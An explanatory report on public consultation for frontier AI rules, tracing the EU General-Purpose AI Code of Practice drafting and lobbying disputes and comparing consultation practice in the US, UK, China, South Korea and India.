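# Public consultation on frontier AI rules, and whether the right to political participation requires it

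## What is public consultation, and which frontier AI rules could it apply to?

In a public consultation, a rule-maker invites anyone to comment on a proposed rule before settling it, without promising to adopt their views. Governments consult on housing plans, food labels and banking rules. In the last few years, some have also consulted on rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The companies that develop those models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write their own rules and sometimes ask outsiders about them. Other frontier AI rules are issued without public consultation, and people disagree about whether law or democratic principle requires it.

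### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes in its survey of competing ones. The simplest definitions are relative to the state of the art. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit cover general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more precise, defining a frontier model or system as one at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar test but excludes systems built on models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes models at the frontier of a specialised field.

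Relative definitions are awkward in law because a developer can move in or out of scope when a competitor's model improves or falls behind. Lawmakers have mostly preferred measurable thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, and the fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

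Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument about which models a rule covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, under Article 51 of the Act, even though the model was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold.

The definition matters for consultation because it decides whom a rule binds. Anyone can look up the 10²⁵ threshold and object that it is too high, but nobody outside government can do the same with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of June 2, 2026, because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. A later order directs federal agencies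 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives a presidential adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that this later order does not specify whether the proposal will become public.

### Who writes the rules

A frontier AI rule, in the broad sense useful here, is any norm aimed at these systems or their developers, binding or not.

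| Kind of rule | Who makes it | When outsiders could have a say |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, often working from a government draft | Before the bill's introduction, at committee hearings, and while amendments are still possible |
| Agency regulation | A regulator, using powers from a statute | When the agency publishes a draft |
| Executive order | A president or other head of government | Before signature, if the drafters choose to ask |
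| Code of practice | Officials or appointed experts, usually with companies | At each draft |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | Inside the committee, then when a draft goes out for comment |
| Guidance | The authority that applies a law | Before publication, if the authority releases a draft |
| Agreement between states | Government negotiators | Before the negotiators fix their position, and again before ratification |
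| Developer's own policy | The company | Whenever the company chooses |

US agencies make regulations through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and answers the significant ones. For statutes, legislatures hold hearings. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cite testimony from legislative hearings on AI and an expert report that the governor had released. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

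But hearings on a statute may never cover the specific rules that developers follow. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but according to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what goes in it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, and the company decides where those thresholds lie. Someone who testified in Sacramento about SB 53 had a say in whether developers must publish such documents, but not in what the documents contain.

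A law's scope can also change after the hearings end. From 2027, the California Department of Technology will reassess some of the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Outsiders could comment during each review if the department allows it.

Some rules don't fit neatly into any of the rows. On September 29, 2026, the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary one-page accord on audits, internal controls and board oversight. Five days later, the president announced a task force that would hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). This came too late to be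 consultation on the accord, but it may count as consultation on whatever follows the report.

### Informing, bargaining, voting and polling

People use "consultation" loosely to cover several other activities, including simply informing the public. When a company posts its safety framework online, for example, readers learn the rule but are given no way to change it.

In a negotiation, the other side has something to trade, while members of the public who answer a consultation can offer only arguments. Major AI companies, for example, engaged directly with the White House on the drafting of the June 2026 executive order, and they had something the government wanted, early access to their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reported for CNN that an earlier draft had a 90-day government review of new models, that many companies preferred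 a shorter one, and that the final text has a period of up to 30 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, just before the White House cancelled the first signing ceremony.

Voting differs from consultation because the count decides the matter. Polling also counts people, but only to measure opinion. A pollster puts fixed questions to a sample chosen to resemble the population, while a consultation attracts whoever cares enough to write, so a good poll is much better evidence of what most people think than a tally of consultation responses. But people may answer a poll without knowing what the options are. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) gives an example from US anti-poverty programmes. Repeated surveys found that poor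 mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing what else was on offer. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the mothers had known that free health insurance was a possibility.

In a targeted consultation, the rule-maker selects the people or organisations that may answer. Another variant of consultation is the deliberative panel, a group of people, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, who study a question before giving their view.

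### How much influence: Arnstein's ladder and the IAP2 spectrum

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, described a ladder of eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens hold over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, because officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees or treat them as the problem. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism", because people can receive information and give their views but the powerful keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power. Arnstein classed an arrangement in Philadelphia as partnership. Residents there had won five of eleven seats on a planning committee, and no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any differences with them.

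The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a practitioners' body, has a more neutral scheme. Its spectrum dates from 1998 and has five levels, each with a promise from the organiser to the public. The table paraphrases the promises in IAP2 (2018) and matches the levels approximately to Arnstein's rungs.

| Level | Promise | Nearest rung | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | Informing | Developers publish the transparency reports that SB 53 requires |
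| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how input influenced the decision | Consultation | A US Commerce Department agency invited public comments in 2024 on models whose weights anyone can download |
| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns | Placation | Participants commented on successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
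| Collaborate | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | Partnership | Under the June 2026 order, US agencies design a voluntary framework with AI developers |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Delegated power or citizen control | In a 2023 Anthropic experiment, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for training a test model |

The last two examples fit their categories only loosely. The collaboration in the June order is with industry rather than the public, and Anthropic kept control of its commercial models. Real examples from the top of either scheme are scarce in AI generally. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a map of participatory AI projects, lists 39 community-led projects and 26 co-design projects, compared with six public consultations and three cases of co-governance. The map covers many kinds of AI project, so it is weak evidence about how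 often governments consult on rules.

The two schemes differ on whether consultation is worthwhile. IAP2 Australasia considers different levels of participation legitimate, depending on the goals, time, resources and level of concern. Arnstein called consultation on its own a sham, because it doesn't assure citizens that anyone will take their views into account. Writers on AI have mostly followed Arnstein. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle of her ladder unless they come with enforceable rights of influence. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find that AI practice typically goes no further than informing or consulting users.

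Arnstein's own evidence is more mixed than the word "sham" suggests. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who overpaid at local shops needed consumer education. During consultation, residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners then dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had no veto, but they knew something the planners did not, and the planners were willing to listen. Consultation on frontier AI rules can probably do no more than give rule-makers information they lack and are willing to use, and even that depends a good deal on how they run it.

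### The steps of a full consultation

A regulator consulting on whether to lower the compute threshold at which its rules start to apply would first give notice by publishing the draft text, a deadline and an address for replies. It would publish these where people will see them and while it could still change its mind. Arnstein complained that residents who learned of a plan near its end had little chance to influence it.

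The regulator publishes background material with the notice. Respondents need to know which models the new threshold would cover, what compliance would cost and which alternatives the regulator considered. Otherwise they are like the mothers who asked for playgrounds without knowing their other options. Vague questions also make responses less informative. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and an observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. Consulting on a classified benchmark is harder still, because officials cannot publish the benchmark for comment.

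Then people need time to answer, especially if responding to consultations is not part of their job. A large developer has policy staff who can reply within days, while a small charity may first have to find someone who understands training compute.

After the deadline, officials group the responses by argument and check the factual claims. Ten thousand copies of one letter contain one argument, although they also show that ten thousand people cared enough to send it. The regulator then publishes which points it accepted, which it rejected, and why. The "consult" promise in the IAP2 spectrum includes this step, so an exercise that collects comments without publishing a response does not meet the spectrum's standard for consultation.

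In the final step, the regulator decides whether to revise the draft. It may leave the text unchanged, in which case the published reasons alone have to show that it considered the comments. If it changes the draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, there is a good case for consulting again.

### What the law adds

An IAP2 working group recommended in July 2026 renaming the "Consult" level "Providing Input", partly because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries, according to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026). That legal weight matters because a rule-maker that skips one of the steps above may have broken a promise, departed from good practice or broken the law, and only a breach of law gives anyone a case in court.

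A treaty binds the states that join it. Soft law consists of guidelines, declarations and interpretations that carry authority but do not bind states as a treaty does. Expert committees called treaty bodies monitor UN human rights treaties and publish interpretations of them, which are soft law. The Human Rights Committee does this for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 25 sets out the right to take part in public affairs. Courts and governments often give these interpretations weight, but a state can still dispute them.

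A right is enforceable in court only if someone is entitled to sue, a judge has the power to apply the provision, and the wording is definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach. In many countries, individuals cannot sue under a treaty until the legislature passes a statute. Drafters can also rule out enforcement. Under section 5(c), a standard clause, the June 2026 order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the US government. If agencies designed the voluntary framework without consulting any outsiders, a plaintiff would need to rely on some other law.

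A remedy is what the court orders once it finds a breach. The court might cancel the rule, send it back for a proper consultation, or declare the process unlawful but leave the rule in force. In the strict sense, a duty to consult is a legal obligation to seek views before deciding, with a remedy of this kind if it is breached.

Any frontier AI rule raises three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the public is consulted, which can be checked in notices, submissions and published replies. The second is whether the public must be consulted, which depends on legal texts and how courts have interpreted them. The third is whether the public should be consulted, which depends on arguments about legitimacy, expertise, speed and secrecy, among other things. The word "right" makes the last two easy to confuse. Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI", under which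 everyone affected by AI systems would be entitled to help govern them. This is a claim about what should happen. One precedent they cite is Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on sharing in scientific advancement. But the Declaration is not a treaty, and sharing in the benefits of science is quite different from a right to comment on a draft regulation.

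## How did the EU consult on its code for the most capable models?

The best documented consultation on a frontier AI rule is the one behind the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, ran a drafting process led by thirteen outside experts. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk but gives little detail about how, so the Code provides it. Developers choose whether to sign the Code. The final safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

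### What Article 56 allows

Under Article 56(3) of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models and the relevant national authorities to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia, independent experts and downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model) "may support the process". The paragraph doesn't define the difference between participating and supporting, but it gives the developers whose conduct the Code covers a more direct role than their critics.

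This paragraph uses the word "may", so it imposes no duty to consult. The AI Office could have invited only developers without breaching it. Recital 116, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*, is hardly firmer. It provides for the AI Office to collaborate with national authorities, and adds that the Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and other experts. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and create no obligations by themselves. Neither passage mentions ordinary members of the public. Most of the openness described below was therefore the AI Office's choice.

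### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office opened a consultation on July 30, 2024, before it had a draft, and received 427 submissions before the consultation closed in September. Anyone who wanted to take part in the drafting had to register by August 25. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary online on September 30, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They came from model developers, downstream companies, civil society and universities, among others.

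Participants then joined one or more of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern it. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the AI Office chose the groups' chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, and for a mix of genders and countries. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Participants could advise, but the chairs decided what went into each draft.

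The first draft came out on November 14. Participants had two weeks to comment, until November 28, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the working groups and plenary met between November 18 and 22. The comment form asked respondents which working groups they belonged to and which sections they wanted to address, according to one completed copy, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The chairs received 354 written submissions. They also heard spoken feedback and polled participants online, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

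The second draft was ready on December 19, three weeks after the deadline. Oliver and colleagues acknowledged that they had been rushed. They had mostly clarified and added detail, and they warned participants not to read anything into an unchanged passage, because they might not have reached it yet. The comment period ran over Christmas to January 15 and drew 336 submissions. The third draft followed in March 2025, and final comments were due at the end of that month. The chairs then worked on the text in private. They missed the Act's deadline of May 2, and the Commission published the final Code on July 10.

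The opening round was a full public consultation. In the later rounds, anyone could read the drafts, but the chairs invited comments only from registered participants and observers. Those rounds were closer to a targeted consultation, though an unusually large one.

The chairs explained some of their changes in short notes after the commitments in the second draft. One note concerns the safety report that a developer sends to the AI Office. The first draft required this report to match what the company used internally for its own decision. Some respondents objected that this was onerous, and it could have led legal departments to demand strict approval before staff researched systemic risks at all. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision. At least one group of commenters therefore changed the Code by argument, though the note doesn't identify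 them.

A bigger change, the removal of performance indicators, is harder to trace. The second draft contained dozens of possible indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, and the chairs asked for feedback on them. The chairs then removed them all from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), made the reporting commitments more precise instead, and told participants not to expect the indicators back.

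### Developers had their own workshops

Much of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl on April 30, 2025. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on policy, and they wanted a stricter Code. They relied on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and confidential lobby papers.

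Their central complaint was that model developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while the other 350 or so organisations could not. Fifteen of the companies on a reported list of invitees, nearly half the total, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had promised to share the workshop minutes with all plenary participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did.

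Everyone else had working group meetings and crowded plenaries. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and others voted them up. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, and sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Up-voting favours questions that many participants share over a point only one specialist has noticed, though it is a sensible way to run a meeting of several hundred people. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said participants couldn't use a chat and could react to speakers only with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document being discussed.

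Short deadlines were hardest on organisations with one or two people following the whole process. Organisations also found it hard to coordinate. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

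Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, but a developer with a separate workshop doesn't need many seats in the plenary, so the headcount doesn't refute the campaigners' complaint.

According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission denied that tech companies had more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements about the workshops. It openly described workshops for providers, and when it announced the first draft, it said that developers had already had a workshop before that draft existed. The two-week deadline is also on record. The claims that minutes were missing and questions were sidestepped come from participants, most of whom were unhappy with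 the result.

Separate workshops are not improper in themselves, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does and Article 56 gives them the more direct role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office gave developers direct access but also let in civil society groups, which the Act didn't oblige it to do. The late timing of the civil society workshop is harder to defend.

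### What happened to discrimination

The risk list was among the most contested parts of the Code. Signatories must analyse each listed risk for every model the chapter covers and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. For an unlisted risk, they first judge whether it is systemic.

Large-scale illegal discrimination was originally on the list, as Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* recorded at the time, but it was later removed.

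| Version | Where discrimination appeared | What signatories had to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Among the types of systemic risk | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Among the selected systemic risks, above a new tier of "additional risks" | Treat it as a systemic risk, leaving aside intentional misuse |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Among other risks "for potential consideration" | Check for it if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
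| Final text, July 2025 | As one example of a possible risk, and as a possible source of risk | Draw on the example when listing possible risks, then judge whether any is systemic |

The final list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In the appendix by Samwald and colleagues, "non-discrimination" is one of many examples, along with privacy, the environment and non-human welfare, and "discriminatory bias" is among the model tendencies that could give rise to a systemic risk. The wording is perhaps a little firmer than in the third draft, since signatories commit to drawing on the examples, but it is still much weaker than making discrimination one of the four entries.

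Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the optional tier. They used identical wording in papers they submitted to EU member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The chairs then made the change. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament wrote in late March to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the drafts were narrowing a law legislators had agreed, and that this was dangerous and undemocratic. Civil society organisations also sent an open letter, but discrimination didn't return to the mandatory list.

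So two large developers asked for a specific change and got it, and the legislators and organisations that objected afterwards did not get it reversed. This is decent evidence of influence, but not proof. The papers went to governments, and nobody has shown whether or how they reached the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes no chair or official on why the text changed. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated with each other, but it doesn't show that they persuaded anyone.

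There was also a legal argument for the change, which could have persuaded the chairs without any lobbying. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably isn't, since a small, old model that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a frontier one. But the same definition expressly covers effects on fundamental rights, and the chairs had pointed out in the second draft that a widely used model can pass discriminatory patterns to many products built on it. Either reading seems defensible.

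There were other pressures in the same direction. Virkkunen had promised in February that the Code would create no "extra burden". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter against the Code, although news of that letter came only after the third draft. An unsigned lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *AI Act Code of Practice*, called for a fundamental revision and complained about external risk assessments, transparency and copyright checks, but did not mention discrimination. The drafts faced many objections, and the chairs may have given up some items to keep others. The submissions on the second draft and the chairs' notes on them would show more about which arguments influenced the chairs than the drafts alone can.

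The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison, the second draft called for copyright "due diligence" on third-party datasets, and the third called for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Here too, the developers had asked for softer terms and authors' organisations for stricter ones.

### The complaint about the contractors

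The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Insiders told the investigators that the contractors managed relations with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If so, the contractors had some influence over which points the chairs noticed.

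All three contractors had links to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone was helping French companies deploy Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services and works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. The investigation contains no example of a contractor distorting or burying a comment.

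In June 2025, the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the outcome, Kroet reported. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The section on integrity in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* covers other conflict-of-interest cases but not this one. In spring 2026, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* in The Brussels Times listed three ongoing AI inquiries, and this was not among them.

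### Who signed, and what came next

Because the Code is voluntary, developers could bargain as well as comment. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give developers only enough to get them to sign. Charities could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them.

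A day after the Code was published, Meta and Google were still undecided about signing and OpenAI was studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code in August 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, despite any concessions the chairs made between the second draft and the final text.

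The Code has been hard to change since its approval. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the Code exempts developers from energy disclosures that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only judge the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026, and asked the Commission to clarify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*; Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). If the Commission is right, outsiders could get a single provision changed only during the drafting rounds, at least until the Code's next review.

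The Commission used a simpler procedure for its own guidelines on which general-purpose models and companies the rules cover. It took written comments for a month in April and May 2025 and published the guidelines that July. It returned to working groups for a code on labelling AI-generated content, a subject that extends well beyond frontier models. According to the European Commission, that process began in September 2025 with six independent experts and just over 187 participants, about a fifth as many as took part in the process for the first code.

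Technical standards may eventually replace the Code. In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues described it as a possible bridge until the EU has harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Standards bodies are less open than the AI Office was. In 2025 the European Ombudsman began examining how the Commission ensures transparency and balance in the drafting of AI standards. A civil society organisation had complained that the two European bodies responsible don't have to disclose who works on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings.

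## How do other governments seek views, and which rules are made without asking?

The EU's AI Office published three drafts of its general-purpose AI code and took comments on each. Governments elsewhere have rarely gone that far on frontier AI. The United States has mostly asked open questions before it had a draft to share. China, South Korea and India have published texts for comment but said little about the comments they received. Several American measures aimed specifically at frontier developers came out of private dealings between officials and companies.

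### The United States asks before it drafts

On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan, a list of priorities for federal AI policy. Anyone could answer until March 15. The office received 10,068 comments and put them online in April, and the White House published the plan on July 23.

This was a request for information, which an agency issues when it has no proposed rule yet. Respondents had no draft to criticise, and the office did not have the duty to answer comments that an agency has in notice-and-comment rulemaking. It published the comments but did not say which suggestions it had adopted or why it had rejected others. President Trump's executive order of January 23, which commissioned the plan, had already made American dominance in AI the goal, so respondents could hope to influence only how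 the plan would pursue it.

A narrower request a year later got a better response. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and works on AI standards within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It asked how to secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with little human intervention. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gave people 60 days to respond, from January 8 to March 9. NIST (2026) wanted to hear from developers, deployers and computer security researchers, among others, and planned to use the answers for voluntary guidelines and its own research.

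Cybersecurity Dive reported from the docket that more than 930 organisations and individuals commented. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) put the number of substantive comments at over 80 in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The rest were presumably short or off-topic, which is a reason to be careful with headline totals, including the 10,068 for the Action Plan.

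The most common position among the substantive comments was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. Only one filer, a trade association for app developers called ACT, directly raised the danger that guidance designed around the largest companies' resources could shut out small developers. Simply counting comments would have obscured that point, but Wallsten and Oh Lam discussed it, though they thought the market too fragmented for it to be a major problem yet. They were more worried that NIST's choice of one technical design would become a barrier to entry. They also doubted that a NIST standard would be voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers are likely to treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care.

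NIST published its reply, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026, about ten weeks after the deadline. Commenters agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices need adapting. They also wanted the government to offer implementation guidance and help companies share information. The summary is useful, but it can't report how the comments changed a proposal, because NIST had asked a question and there was no proposal yet. NIST would have to explain how the comments affected the guidelines when it publishes them.

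The agent request overlapped with two others. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), submissions for listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption were due on March 20, and comments on a concept paper about agent identity were due on April 2. An organisation responding to all three had to meet three deadlines in less than four weeks.

The record of public consultation on binding federal rules is thinner. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's export control bureau proposed requiring frontier developers to report on their large training runs. It allowed 30 days for comment and never made the rule final. In January 2025, the same bureau issued export controls that covered the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models. It put the rule into effect first and invited comments for the following 120 days. Two days before the comment period ended, it announced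 that it would rescind the rule.

In US states, most of the argument has taken place in legislatures. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 without implementing regulations, because the statute itself sets out the main duties. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect in January 2027, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules under the act, and would normally publish a draft for comment. Illinois's law requires annual independent audits from 2028, and what auditors check could matter more to outsiders than the audit requirement itself.

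### Britain has no bill to consult on yet

The UK government consulted quite thoroughly on AI regulation in 2023. It published a white paper, took comments for twelve weeks, received more than 400 written responses and replied in February 2024 with a summary for each question. The white paper relied on existing regulators and proposed no new AI law.

The government has hinted at an AI bill for some time, but by October 2026 it had not published a consultation on one, as a legal commentary on Mondaq also noted. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused" and recommended a new law with an independent oversight body. OpenAI suggested AI-specific rules with a central role for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Members of the public can write to their MP about either idea, but they have no government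 text to respond to.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been more active. In October 2026, it opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of AI agents, closing on November 20. It sought views from "developers, deployers and other experts", so the exercise was closer to a targeted consultation than a public one. Here too, the regulator asked before drafting. It will use the evidence for guidance and for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

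The regulator is, however, conducting research with the public to find out what concerns them about the personalisation of chatbots, including those people use as companions.

### China, South Korea and India publish a text first

China regulates by type of service more than by how advanced a model is. The World Internet Conference's review of governance lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, agents and human-like interaction. These rules cover both frontier models and much weaker ones when companies offer them to the public.

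The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually publishes draft rules and takes comments for about 30 days. It did so for the generative AI rules in April 2023, the labelling rules in September 2024 and the rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The generative AI rules changed a lot after the draft, which required providers to ensure that training data and output were accurate and to retrain a model within three months if it produced prohibited content. In the final version, the regulator asked for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month limit and exempted systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

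Chinese companies and academics had criticised the draft on these points, so outside views probably mattered. But the regulator published neither the comments nor a count of them, and other ministries were also pressing for softer rules to help the industry grow, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the consultation. Chinese respondents in 2023 had a full draft to comment on. American respondents to the Action Plan did not, but they could read everyone else's submissions afterwards.

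South Korea sought comments on how widely its frontier AI safety duties should apply. Its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, but the legislature left the compute threshold for those duties to a government decree. The science ministry showed an early version of the decree in September 2025, then put the formal draft out for comment from November 12 to December 22. The draft set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The ministry could still lower the threshold in response to comments, but the legislature had already decided that the duties should exist.

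In India, a government subcommittee published a report on AI governance in January 2025. The IT ministry first gave people three weeks to comment, then extended the deadline by a month, to February 27, which helped anyone without a policy team. It reportedly received more than 2,500 submissions. A second committee then wrote the final guidelines, which the ministry released in November 2025. They are voluntary and cover AI generally, including frontier models. The public had commented on the first committee's report and didn't see the second committee's text until it was finished, so it is hard to trace what effect any comment had.

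### Orders and testing agreements

US presidents don't have to consult the public before signing an executive order, and President Trump has not done so for his orders on frontier AI. He signed one in January 2025, three days after taking office. Another, signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft of that order had leaked about three weeks earlier, so state officials and campaigners were able to object in public, though the government had not asked for their views. The order left room for some later participation by instructing the federal communications regulator to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models.

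The June 2026 order on frontier models had more outside input than either, but nearly all of it came from the industry, as the dispute over the length of government review showed.

Officials also negotiate testing agreements with companies. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, and announced them once they were signed. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers agreeing to testing. Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to Mondaq. A public consultation might have improved the terms of such agreements, for example on what the testers should publish, but it couldn't have made a developer accept them. That is an argument for requiring testing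 by law, since the public could then comment on the terms and a company couldn't simply decline.

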